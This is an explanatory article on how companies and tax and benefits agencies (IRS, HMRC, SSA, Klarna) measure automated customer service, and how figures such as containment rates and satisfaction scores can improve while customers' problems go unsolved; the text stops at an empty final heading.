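# AI customer service: when company metrics improved and customer outcomes did not

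## What do companies count when they automate customer service?

Customer service automation is the use of software to handle requests for help that a company's staff would otherwise answer by phone, chat or email. It began with recorded phone menus and spread to chatbots on websites. It now includes large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation and, where a company allows it, make changes to a customer's account. Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 support workers in 2024 and handled up to a million chats a day during big sales, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Managers can't read that many chats, so they judge the service by counts. Most of the usual counts describe the conversation, such as how long it lasted or whether a human joined it.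 Only a few describe the customer's problem, so the counts about conversations can improve while the counts about problems do not.

### Three kinds of automation

Scripted chatbots follow a fixed plan. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021) describes how people build them at LivePerson, a company that sells chatbot software. The builder, usually a support specialist with no programming background, sets out a series of steps, the inputs a customer can make at each one, and the system's response to each input. The chatbot fails when a customer does something the builder did not foresee, such as typing a question in reply to "1 for English, 2 for Spanish". The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), runs a chatbot of this kind for people who owe tax. In March 2025, auditors from its watchdog,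 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), typed 53 terms into it. The chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient answer for 44 of them, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

In a second use of software, a language model drafts a reply and a human agent sends it, changes it or ignores it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers an experiment of this kind at Alibaba and tracks how often workers followed the suggestions. Because the customer talks to a person throughout, a company can't measure containment and has to look at speed and ratings instead.

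AI agents talk to customers directly and also take actions. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes them as "executing consequential service actions through backend tools", meaning connections to the company's internal systems. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that an agent at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, typically has 5 to 15 tools. It can reissue a card or adjust a payment plan, and issuing a refund would take another tool. When its confidence is low, it passes the customer to a human.

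Companies often use these systems in sequence. On Taobao, a rule-based chatbot sorts requests first. During an experiment in August 2024, requests it couldn't resolve went to a human agent or, for a small class of standard problems, to an AI agent supervised by a human.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer returned a pair of shoes three weeks ago and has not received a refund. She phones and gets a menu, or opens a chat and gets a chatbot. Either way, the software starts a log. For a phone menu, the log can include an entry for each prompt and each key she presses.

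A customer whose refund is stuck picks "returns and refunds" and reads that refunds can take ten working days. If she then closes the chat, the company counts the conversation as contained because no human agent took part. It would count the conversation the same way if an AI agent had found the stuck payment and released it.

If a customer asks for a person, the company logs an escalation. Software can also trigger one. In the Taobao experiment, the AI agent began 11,069 chats under supervision. A monitoring algorithm escalated 44.1% of them because the request was beyond the AI agent's abilities, and another 8.6% because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Human supervisors stepped in on their own initiative in 12.3%. The remaining 35.0% never reached a human, and this share is the containment rate.

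Now she waits. If she has phoned, the automatic call distributor (the system that queues callers and directs them to staff) produces reports on the wait. If she hangs up before anyone answers, it counts as an abandoned call in the *Glossary of Terms* from CCMA, a British trade body for call centres.

Once a human agent picks up, the system times the conversation. If the agent cannot help and transfers the customer, the system creates more records. In the call-centre data behind *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026), each transfer opens a new sub-call, so one missing refund can take up two or three rows. At the end, the agent chooses a closing code. IRS live chat staff have three to choose from, including "Resolved or deflected", which covers both taxpayers whose questions were answered and those sent to another part of the IRS. A company using a similar code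 would count a shopper sent to the payments department the same way as one who had received her refund.

The company then sends the customer a survey, which she may skip. If her refund still has not arrived the next week, she may write again, and the company can link the two contacts through her customer number. The payment system records the refund's arrival, but none of the support figures described so far use that record.

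### The formulas

No binding standard defines these terms. The international standard for call centres, ISO's *Customer contact centres* (2017), puts its guidelines on metrics in an "informative" annex, so they are optional. *What is call containment rate?*, from the vendor 365agents, says that people often use containment and deflection interchangeably. The definitions below distinguish between the two.

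| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Time window | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Conversations that end without reaching a human | Conversations begun with the automated system | Reporting period, such as a month | Company logs |
| Deflection rate | Expected requests for human help, minus the requests that reached a human | Expected requests for human help | Reporting period, compared with a forecast or an earlier period | Logs plus an estimate |
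| Resolution rate | Problems solved | Problems customers brought | Long enough for the fix to take effect | The customer's answer, or a check of the account |
| First-contact resolution | Problems solved in the first contact | Problems customers brought | The first contact, plus a waiting period if the company infers the result | The customer's answer; logs give only an inference |
| Repeat contact rate | Contacts after which the customer returns about the same problem | All contacts | A set period, such as seven days | Logs, if the company can match the problems |
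| Average handle time | Total time from start to finish of all contacts | Number of contacts | Reporting period | Company logs |
| Customer satisfaction score | Sum of the ratings, or number of favourable ones | Ratings received | Straight after the contact | The customer's answer |

Containment looks like the simplest of these, and even here the denominator moves. OpsDog's *IVR/VRU Containment Rate* (2017), from a benchmarking firm, divides by all incoming calls in the period, which gives a lower rate wherever some callers bypass the menu. Some companies drop very short calls from the total as misdials. The larger point is that containment and resolution measure different things about the same conversation. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested AI voice agents on simulated calls. They completed 29.1% of the calls, yet transferred only 4.1% of calm callers and 7.6% of angry ones to a human. (The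 angry callers never asked for a transfer, and the designers meant the AI agents to finish every task.)

Deflection is harder to measure. The Australian customer-service institute CSIA defines it as redirecting or preventing enquiries from reaching live staff by offering another channel. To calculate a deflection rate, a company has to estimate how many people would otherwise have asked for a human. An IRS official quoted in Thomson Reuters' *IRS official voice chat bots continue to streamline service* gave one deflection figure and one containment figure, which are not comparable. He said the chatbots cut demand for live chat by 70%, which is deflection, and the voice bots "retain" between 30 and 40% of callers, which is containment.

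First-contact resolution comes closest to what a customer would care about. Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times* says the IRS was developing a measure of this sort, the share of calls in which staff resolve the taxpayer's issue during the first contact. A company that does not ask customers whether their issue was resolved has to infer it, usually from their silence, which is called assumed resolution.

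Repeat contact is a better basis for inferring whether an issue was resolved, because it is something the customer did. Wang and colleagues count a "retrial" when a customer comes back about the same issue within seven days, and 43% of chats on Taobao led to one. Repeat contact is still a proxy, because customers may give up without coming back, or come back only to ask when their money will arrive.

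Nubank uses a hybrid measure, the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs that automated channels resolve without escalation. Calculating it requires evidence that the need was resolved as well as a log of escalations. Gupta and colleagues point out that there is usually a trade-off between this rate and customer satisfaction, because a bank can raise its ratings by sending hard cases and annoyed customers straight to humans, which lowers the self-service rate. But both measures rose when Nubank tested a new agent for card-delivery problems against its earlier versions. The self-service rate went up by 29 percentage points. Transactional net promoter score, which asks customers right after a contact how likely they are to recommend the service, went up by 37 points and ended 10 points below the score for expert human agents.

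Handle time can measure either how long a chat lasts or how long a worker spends on it. The average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds, but workers were handling about three chats at once and were active in each for only 248 seconds. The total duration is closer to the customer's wait, while the active time is closer to the labour cost. The recorded duration also depends on someone closing the chat. At the IRS, a chat that staff leave open continues until the system closes it after four hours.

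Satisfaction scores come from customers, but only a few of them give ratings. Taobao customers rated 17% of chats, so the average score of 3.57 out of 5 leaves out the other 83%.

### Where containment came from

Containment is a measure from phone menus. By the early 2000s, call centres had used touch-tone menus for more than a decade, and callers disliked them. Peterson and Suhm (2005) criticised how call centres judged these menus in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, a patent that belonged to Verizon, the American phone company. They complained that the standard reports counted any call that ended inside the menu as "resolved", whether or not the caller had learned anything useful.

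They instead counted the labour the menu saved. They split its work into tasks such as capturing an account number, sending the caller to the right team and reading out information. For each task, they multiplied the share of calls in which the menu completed it by the seconds a human agent would have needed, and added up the results. A caller who keyed in an account number (15 seconds saved) and heard useful information (40 seconds) before reaching a human saved an agent 55 seconds. Only 1% of callers did that, so it added roughly half a second to the average. In their example of 3,636 calls, the menu fully handled 2%, while 18.7% of callers hung up without getting anything useful. The menu saved an average of 13.4 seconds of agent time per call.

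This measure was less misleading than the one it was meant to replace, but it still measured only what the company saved. The reason Peterson and Suhm gave was that human agents cost at least four times as much as everything else in a call centre combined.

Automation appeals to finance departments mostly because a phone menu costs much less than a live agent. *IVR Optimization Improves Service and Reduces Costs* (Fluss, 2017) puts the cost of a call with a live agent at $3.00 to $6.50 and the cost of a phone menu at 3 to 25 cents a minute. At those prices, avoiding 10,000 agent calls saves $30,000 to $65,000, minus at most a few thousand dollars for the callers' short time in the menu. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose menu fulfils more than ten million requests a year and saves about $100 million, or nearly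 $10 a request. Both sources are consultancies, so their figures may overstate the savings, but the arithmetic is sound and a company already has the two numbers it needs to do it.

Companies have no equally convenient measure for problems the software leaves unsolved. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011), a study of AT&T's automated phone service, named the costs of two kinds of error. Transferring a call the system could have handled incurs a "lost automation cost", and keeping a call it then fails to handle incurs a "system failure cost". The study weighted them equally. A finance department can calculate the first from the payroll, but the second depends on what a badly served customer does next.

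Academic research did little to fill the gap. Higgins and colleagues note that containment is one of the industry's most common measures but is rare in the research literature. They explain that most research systems have no human staff to escalate to, so the measure doesn't apply.

### What a customer outcome is

Customer outcomes are whether the contact solved the customer's problem, whether the information was correct, and how much time and money the customer lost or saved. In the refund case, they are whether and when the money arrived, whether the ten-day promise was true, and how long she spent trying to get the refund.

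The US tax agency, the IRS, is in an internal dispute over how to count resolved inquiries. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, asked the agency to measure results. The IRS answered that it was preparing a Customer Response Rate for October 2026, which would give the "overall percentage of taxpayer inquiries resolved". The rate's numerator is the calls and live chats that staff answer plus the paper cases they close, so an answered call counts as resolved. The Advocate replied that reaching a live agent, a voicebot or a chatbot is not enough, and that the measure must include whether the taxpayer's issue was resolved.

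The IRS also told the Advocate that it already surveys chatbot users and asks whether the chatbot helped with their issue. TIGTA audited only the chat tools of the agency's collection arm, where officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the answers to the survey on those tools.

A company can learn the outcome by asking customers, checking the account, or having experts read the conversations. For *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), specialists reviewed 747 support interactions to judge whether the replies and actions met the customer's needs. They found at least one error in 25.9% of interactions in the control group and in 9.3% of those handled by a newly trained AI agent.

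## How can the figures improve while customers do worse?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down when officials used them to guide policy. In customer service, a chatbot's containment rate gives managers some idea of how many problems it solves when customers can easily reach a human, since most of those who stay with the chatbot do so because it is helping. Managers with a containment target can improve the chatbot, but it is quicker to move the "speak to an agent" button three menus down, which raises containment without solving anyone's problem.

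Companies rarely publish data showing what their managers did. The best documentation comes from three public agencies whose auditors publish their findings: the IRS; the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits; and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. All three automate part of their service, but the IRS measure that has drawn the most criticism covers calls to human staff.

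### A worked example

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a month. Half of them end with the chatbot and never reach a human, though customers who want a human can get one easily. The company then makes it harder to reach one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests contained by the chatbot | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Problems the chatbot solves | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Requests that reach a human | 5,000 | 3,000 |
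| Problems the humans solve | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| **Containment rate** | 50% | 70% |
| **Problems solved, out of 10,000** | 85% | 71% |
| Resolution rate if every contained request counts as solved | 95% | 97% |
| Satisfied customers among those who answer the survey | 850 of 880 (97%) | 710 of 768 (92%) |

The survey row assumes that 10% of customers whose problem was solved answer the survey and say they are satisfied, and that 2% of customers whose problem was not solved answer and say they are not satisfied.

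The human agents still solve 90% of the requests that reach them. The additional failures all come from the 2,000 requests that used to reach a human and now stay with the chatbot. Humans would have solved 1,800 of these at their usual rate. The chatbot solves only 400 more requests than it used to, so 1,400 more customers are left with an unsolved problem. If a live call costs $3.00 to $6.50, the range Fluss gave in 2017, the company saves $6,000 to $13,000 a month, or roughly $4 to $9 for each additional unsolved problem.

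Higher containment can also leave customers better off. If the chatbot had solved 1,900 of the extra 2,000 requests, more customers would have had their problems solved than before, and the containment rate would still have been 70%.

### Customers who give up

After the change, 2,600 of the 7,000 contained customers leave without a solution, up from 1,000. A company that relies on assumed resolution counts them all as solved, so its reported resolution rate rises from 95% to 97%.

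HMRC has lost track of customers in this way on a large scale. It plays recorded messages that direct callers to its website, and it ends the call after some of them. *Customer service* (2024), an audit by Britain's National Audit Office, reports that about a third of calls ended after such a message in the first 11 months of the 2023-24 financial year, up from about a quarter in earlier years. HMRC could not follow people from the phone to the website, so it did not know how many solved their problem there. Of the callers who heard such a message, 28% were satisfied, compared with 63% of those who spoke to an adviser. Some of the dissatisfied callers may have found their answer online but still resented being turned away.

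The Social Security Administration (SSA) counts a call as handled by automation if the system gives at least one response or completes a task and the caller does not go on to an employee. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), up from about 300,000 a month the year before, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency's new phone system includes a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Many callers presumably got what they wanted from it, such as the address of a local office, without waiting, but the count would also include a caller who heard an answer to the wrong question and hung up.

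The IRS's "level of service" for automation, which counts calls completed by voicebots as successes, was 70.5% for most of fiscal year 2025. Yet 49% of people who answered a survey question about the voicebot for tracking refunds said it had not helped, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). For the voicebot that tracks amended returns, the figure was 60%. Callers could still reach a human, and on the IRS's main line for individuals, 14.5 million of the 23.4 million callers who reached a voicebot did so.

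### Wrong answers that customers believe

A customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain or ask for a human. Her conversation raises the containment rate (the share of conversations that never reach a human agent) and probably shortens the average handle time, and she may leave a good rating. For example, a shopper whose refund is stuck may thank the chatbot for wrongly telling her that the money will arrive in ten days.

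The worked example leaves this out because it counts every customer with an unsolved problem as dissatisfied. After the change, there are 2,900 such customers. Suppose 500 of them believe a wrong answer, and they answer the survey as often and as favorably as customers whose problems were solved. Measured satisfaction would then be 94% instead of 92%, with no change in the number of problems solved.

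The public audits offer little direct evidence on this mechanism, because neither the customer nor the agency knows about the error at the time. In its audit of the IRS's chat tools, TIGTA warned that inaccurate or insufficient information could lead people to file an incorrect tax return or contact the agency again, but it did not count how many had done so. Users would notice many of the chatbot faults it found, such as broken links.

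The evidence about human agents is better, and it shows that an answered call is weak evidence of a good answer. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines. About one in four callers did not receive good service (Journal of Accountancy, *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*). At HMRC, reviewers checked about 0.1% of customer contacts in 2023-24 and found that advisers had not fully followed procedures in 34% of those checked. Procedural mistakes often do no harm, and HMRC judged 97% of the cases financially accurate. But the sample included requests such as changes of address, which can't be financially inaccurate, so the accuracy rate for tax questions is probably lower.

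### Problems that move to another channel or a later date

The clearest case of Goodhart's law in these audits comes from the IRS and has little to do with automation. The agency's "level of service" is roughly the share of callers who reach a human after asking for one. In the 2022 tax filing season, it was about 16% on the agency's main phone lines. The Treasury Secretary set a target of 85% for 2023, and the IRS met it. The rate then stayed at 87% or 88% for two more years, and average waits fell from 28 minutes to three.

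The IRS achieved this partly by moving staff from paperwork to phones. Its systems did not let them process paper between calls, so in fiscal year 2025 staff on the main lines sat idle for about 1.3 million hours. During that year's filing season, about 2.6 million amended returns and nearly 750,000 letters were waiting. The National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, describes the result as a loop in which people whose letters go unanswered phone to ask about them, and the IRS then needs more staff on the phones. An agency can count each of those calls as answered even if the caller learns only that the letter is still waiting. Collins had already written in 2024 that the measure was "causing the IRS to prioritize the wrong work", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS should be more transparent when communicating phone service metrics, report says*.

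Her argument is convincing about the idle hours, which resulted directly from staffing for the target. It is weaker on how much of the backlog the target caused, because the pandemic had already left the IRS with a large amount of paper to process. Phone service did improve for people who called the main lines in spring.

HMRC's problem was closer to the one that companies face, because it was trying to move customers from phones to digital services. It estimated that 72% of calls in 2023-24 were "failure demand", up from 65% in 2018-19. These are calls caused by HMRC's own errors and delays, by customers chasing progress, or by customers' mistakes. The share can rise without service getting worse, because as simple questions move online, failure demand makes up more of the remaining calls even if the number of such calls stays the same. HMRC expects the share to keep rising for this reason.

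In a 2022 survey, 69% of people who had used both HMRC's phone and online services said they phoned because they could not resolve their issue online. Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20 but spent only 6% less time on them, because the average call grew from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds. The National Audit Office tested HMRC's chatbot and found that about half of its sample queries would still need an adviser. The digital services did work well for straightforward tasks, and 83% of people surveyed after using one were satisfied, a far better score than the phone service received.

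Customers who return with unsolved problems can add to the number of contained conversations. In the worked example, suppose 1,000 of the customers with unsolved problems write again the next month and the chatbot contains 70% of those conversations. The company then logs another 700 contained conversations and its containment rate stays at 70%, whether or not the chatbot solves any problems this time.

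The SSA may also have moved some of its problems from the phone line to its local offices. Since July 2025, about 1,000 local office employees have answered the national phone line each day, and they do none of their office work on those days. Average phone waits fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Managers said they had seen no major issues in the offices, but the auditors did not check.

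### Who answers the survey

In the worked example, measured satisfaction falls by about four points, while the share of problems solved falls by 14 points. After the change, customers with unsolved problems are 29% of all customers but submit less than 8% of survey responses. The company could notice that total responses have dropped from 880 to 768, but a small change in response rates has many possible causes.

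The bias can also run the other way. If 10% of customers with unsolved problems answered and only 2% of the others did, measured satisfaction would fall from 53% to 33%, making the service look much worse than it is. A company can't tell which way its own survey is biased unless it knows something about the customers who don't answer. On Taobao, those customers accounted for more than four-fifths of chats.

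The IRS's worst score came from the survey on its website chatbots, where 80% of responses from January to August 2025 were negative. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the score doesn't show that the chatbots failed 80% of users.

Sometimes an agency decides who can answer its survey. In fiscal year 2025, 87% of respondents to the SSA's survey after calls said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but only people who spoke to an employee could take the survey. The 34.7 million callers whom automation handled, slightly more than half of everyone the agency counts as served, could only leave feedback on its website. The 87% is therefore evidence about the SSA's employees and can't support any claim about the automated service.

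The IRS survey similarly misses callers whose line drops, because it comes at the end of the call. The Taxpayer Advocate Service asked the agency to track dropped calls and analyse their causes. The IRS did not adopt the recommendation, saying it has no reliable way to tell whether the taxpayer, the employee or a technical fault ended a call. The Advocate then suggested inviting callers to opt in to a survey at the start of the call, so they could respond even if it failed.

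### What goes in the denominator

An agency can leave out failed contacts without falsifying anything. It only has to choose a total that does not include them.

HMRC's main phone measure was the share of "adviser attempts" it handled, which was 67% in the first 11 months of 2023-24. Scaled up to a full year, the figures are 36.5 million calls received, 12.3 million deflected by recorded messages, and 16.3 million answered. HMRC therefore answered 45% of all calls, but 67% of those it did not deflect. It could have reached its 85% target by deflecting another 5 million of the calls it failed to answer, without answering any more. When HMRC closed or restricted four helplines that year, it expected its reported phone performance to improve, partly because fewer people would try to call.

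The IRS chose which phone lines and months to include in its reported level of service. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) compares the 88% that the agency announced for the 2024 filing season with the 63% for all its staffed lines. On the main lines alone, the full-year level was 65%. The line for suspected identity theft, which people often called because the IRS had frozen their refund, had a level of 17% during the filing season.

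The formula also leaves out callers who hang up before they join a queue. In fiscal year 2025, the IRS's main lines received more than 70 million calls and staff answered about 19 million, or 27%, while the official level of service was 60%. The 27% figure understates how many callers got help, because some of the others got what they needed from a recording, though the IRS does not know how many.

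The IRS's live chat for people who owe tax has the same flaw. Users reach this service through a chatbot, and the IRS left chats out of its resolution rate if the user quit before a human joined. There were 33,781 such chats from February to December 2023 and 103,057 in 2024. Staff resolved 58% of chats over the two years if these are excluded, and 46% if they are included. Both rates are rough because the underlying data were poor, with one employee recorded as handling 603 chats at once.

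The SSA offers a callback to anyone who faces a wait of more than five minutes, and its average waiting time counts those who accept straight away as having waited zero minutes. If one caller holds for 21 minutes and two others choose a callback, the average is seven minutes, although none of them waited seven minutes. In fiscal year 2025, 23.8 million people received callbacks and 9.3 million waited on hold. The average also excludes about 25 million calls that ended without any service.

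| Agency and period | Headline figure | Broader figure | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, 2024 filing season | 88% level of service on 33 main lines | 63% on all 60 staffed lines | Small: the measure is mostly about human staff |
| HMRC, April 2023 to February 2024 | 67% of attempts to reach an adviser | 45% of all calls | Large: recorded messages turned callers away |
| SSA, September 2025 | 7-minute average wait | 19 minutes for callers who held, 62 minutes for a callback | Moderate: software offered the callbacks and handled simple questions |

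### How the agencies replied

The IRS rejected both of TIGTA's 2025 recommendations, to publicise the level of service and the waiting times for all staffed lines throughout the year. It argued that the level of service does not reflect taxpayers' experience, a point critics had already made, and that waiting times for more than 100 lines would confuse the public. In January 2026 it replaced the measure with an "Assistor Service Rate", which adds live chats but still counts contacts answered. By the old measure, service on the main lines fell to 73% in the 2026 filing season, and average waits rose to eight minutes, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*. The agency had lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first five months of 2025.

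The IRS was more receptive on chat and accepted all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. In a written response quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, Lia Colbert, who runs the division responsible, said the programme reduces waiting times and serves millions of taxpayers a year. But TIGTA had found that the IRS could not support its earlier claims about saving time, because it had never analysed how well the chat tools performed.

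The Social Security Administration (2025) presented its audit as a vindication, and it largely was. The inspector general recalculated the published figures and found them accurate. The seven-minute figure exaggerated how good the service was, but service did improve, even on measures the agency did not headline. Between January and September 2025, the average wait for callers who held fell from 100 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback fell from 152 minutes to 62.

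The agency's choice of what to publish is harder to defend. In March 2025 it began posting the average wait for callers who stayed on hold on its website, but it had removed that figure by April, and in July it removed the callback waits too. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the SSA had changed its wait-time measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The longer figures would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to call during a lunch break.

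HMRC announced further helpline closures in March 2024 but withdrew the plan a day later, after criticism from tax advisers and other groups. That May the British government gave it £51 million to get back to answering 85% of calls to advisers, according to Tax Journal's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service, says NAO*. The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, welcomed the money but pointed out that HMRC still had to save at least £116 million that year. One of the institute's officers later said in Tax Adviser's *HMRC need to break vicious cycle of 'failure demand'* that the investment may have made it easier to get through. The same article cited another National Audit Office report, which still put failure demand at almost three-quarters of calls.

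## What happened at Klarna?

Most of the public evidence about customer service at Klarna comes from the company itself, whereas auditors had access to records at the IRS, HMRC and the SSA. Klarna is a Swedish bank best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers delay a payment or split it up. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 support agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality". Klarna kept the chatbot, although some reports treated his statement as the end of a failed experiment. No published data show how far quality fell.

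### The hiring freeze and the launch

Klarna began shrinking before it had the chatbot. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in a 2022 funding round, according to *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), The Star's syndicated copy of Bloomberg's interview with Siemiatkowski. Klarna cut about 800 jobs that year. Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that none of those people were support agents. Klarna employed no support agents of its own and used large outside suppliers instead.

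Accounts differ on when the hiring freeze began. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* and The Next Web (2024) both date it to December 2023, but Siemiatkowski told CBS News that recruiting stopped in October. According to EMARKETER, the freeze did not apply to engineers. The Next Web reported that Klarna had attributed the freeze to "productivity gains" from AI. Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive (2025), citing the company's stock-market filing. Its workforce shrank by 21% each year. About 20% of Klarna's staff leave voluntarily every year, so the company would shrink by about that much without dismissing anyone if it stopped replacing them.

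The chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, went live worldwide in early 2024. A month later Klarna announced that it had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were resolving their issues in under two minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, and satisfaction scores were "on par" with those of human agents. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

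### What "700 agents" and "$40 million" measured

The 700 figure was a measure of work, but many later accounts turned it into 700 dismissals. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had needed about 3,000 outsourced agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. He said no Klarna employee would lose a job in the short term because of the chatbot. That statement doesn't cover the suppliers' staff, some of whom may have lost their jobs or moved to other clients. Investors expected suppliers to suffer, and shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell sharply after the announcement.

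Klarna's figures also show that the 11 minutes can't be the time an agent spent working on each chat. If 700 agents had split the 2.3 million conversations, each would have handled about 3,300 in a month. Taking them one at a time, for 11 minutes each, would require 600 hours, but an agent who works 160 hours a month would have only about three minutes per conversation. Perhaps Klarna's agents handled several chats at once, as Taobao's do, or the 11 minutes included time spent waiting. Klarna may also have left out conversations that would never have needed an agent. Whichever explanation is right, the 700 is an estimate of labour saved, and it would be just as high if the chatbot had sent many of those customers away with a wrong answer.

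Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them. If the first month's conversation volume was typical, that works out to roughly $1.50 per conversation.

Alex Johnson, who writes the newsletter Fintech Takes (2025), questioned how much of Klarna's saving came from the chatbot. The company's filing put customer service and operations costs at $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before the chatbot arrived, and by $37 million in 2024, the year it did. This is a good argument against crediting the chatbot with the whole decline, but a weaker one against the $40 million estimate, because Klarna was comparing its spending with a budget. The value of purchases made through Klarna also grew by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so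 support costs might have risen in 2024 without the chatbot.

### What the other figures could show about customers

Klarna's claim that the chatbot "handled" two-thirds of chats is hard to interpret, because "handled" could include chats that the chatbot passed to a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested it in 2024 and found that it repeated Klarna's help pages word for word and quickly sent him to human support, though he praised it for not making things up. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes his conclusion that it "acts basically as a filter to get to customer support". If Klarna counted chats like his, the two-thirds is the share of chats in which the chatbot took part. If it left them out, the figure is closer to a containment rate, the share of chats that never reach a person. Neither figure measures how many problems the chatbot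 solved.

The drop from 11 minutes to two was probably a real benefit for people with simple questions, such as when their next payment was due. Customers could also get help at any hour and in more than 35 languages, which Siemiatkowski said was a huge improvement for immigrants and expatriates. But a chat can also end in under two minutes because the customer gave up on getting a refund problem fixed. The average for human agents also included harder problems, which take longer whoever handles them.

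The same difference in difficulty could distort the comparison of satisfaction scores. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple problems and 70% of those with hard ones. The chatbot takes over most of the simple problems and satisfies 75% of those customers. The humans are left with a mix that is three-quarters hard, so they also satisfy 75%. The chatbot is on par with the humans, even though humans would have satisfied 90% of its customers. Klarna may have corrected for this, but readers can't tell from "on par" alone. Siemiatkowski also told CBS News that people "who choose to interact with the AI chatbot" were very happy with it, but people who choose a chatbot are likely to have problems that suit it.

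The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is the best evidence in Klarna's favour, because a chatbot that solved more problems would reduce repeat inquiries. Klarna itself attributed the drop to the chatbot being "more accurate in errand resolution". But the chatbot had been live worldwide for only a month, so customers who wrote in the last week had only a few days to come back. Unless Klarna allowed for that, the figure overstates the drop. Customers who gave up would also have reduced the number of repeat inquiries.

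Siemiatkowski said another measure, the chatbot's mistakes, was the most important. He told CBS News that Klarna wanted the chatbot to make fewer and less severe mistakes than humans and was monitoring this very closely, but he gave no numbers. A published comparison of mistakes on similar requests would have answered much of the question about quality.

Klarna measured how customers fared by tracking satisfaction, repeat contact and mistakes, and it published results for the first two. But outsiders lacked the details needed to compare outcomes for similar customers with similar problems.

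### The May 2025 interview

Siemiatkowski gave the Bloomberg interview a little over 14 months after the first claims. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", and the result was "lower quality". He added that better human support was "the way of the future for us" and that it was critical for customers to know they could always reach a human. He had told CBS News in 2024 that people should still have that option.

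Klarna now planned to recruit agents who would log in remotely and choose their own hours, in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup". He hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna customers. Two of these agents were working at the time. Klarna eventually aimed to replace the "few thousand human agents" at its suppliers.

In Siemiatkowski's remark about quality, "this" could refer to either the chatbot or the outsourced human service. Most reports took it to mean the chatbot. He made the remark while explaining a plan to replace outsourced agents with ones Klarna would recruit itself. Klarna had outsourced more of its operations while it was cutting costs. Bloomberg linked the remark to AI, writing in the syndicated copy that Siemiatkowski's pursuit of cost-cutting, "fueled by advancements in artificial intelligence", had gone too far. The version on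 Bloomberg's own site, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), narrows the claim to cost-cutting in customer service. The interview is good evidence that Siemiatkowski thought service had suffered because Klarna put cost first, but weak evidence that the chatbot in particular had performed badly.

Later that month, Klarna reported that customer service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% since early 2023 "whilst maintaining customer satisfaction levels", according to the news release quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Marks 100 Million Customers as Losses Nearly Double*. This seems to conflict with his remark, but both could be true if most customers had simple questions and got faster answers. Average satisfaction could then hold steady while a smaller group with difficult problems got worse service. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group told CX Dive (2025), a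 trade publication, that satisfaction generally stays steady when a company automates the right requests, and that Klarna's chatbot was handling the easy ones.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, was harsher, telling CX Dive (2025) that November that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She said customers had complained of generic answers and of a chatbot that couldn't handle more complicated questions, but she didn't say how many had complained or whether complaints had become more common. These complaints fit the idea that customers with difficult problems lost out, but they don't show how many did. To find out, an outsider would need satisfaction scores or resolution rates over time for simple and difficult requests separately.

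### Did Klarna reverse course?

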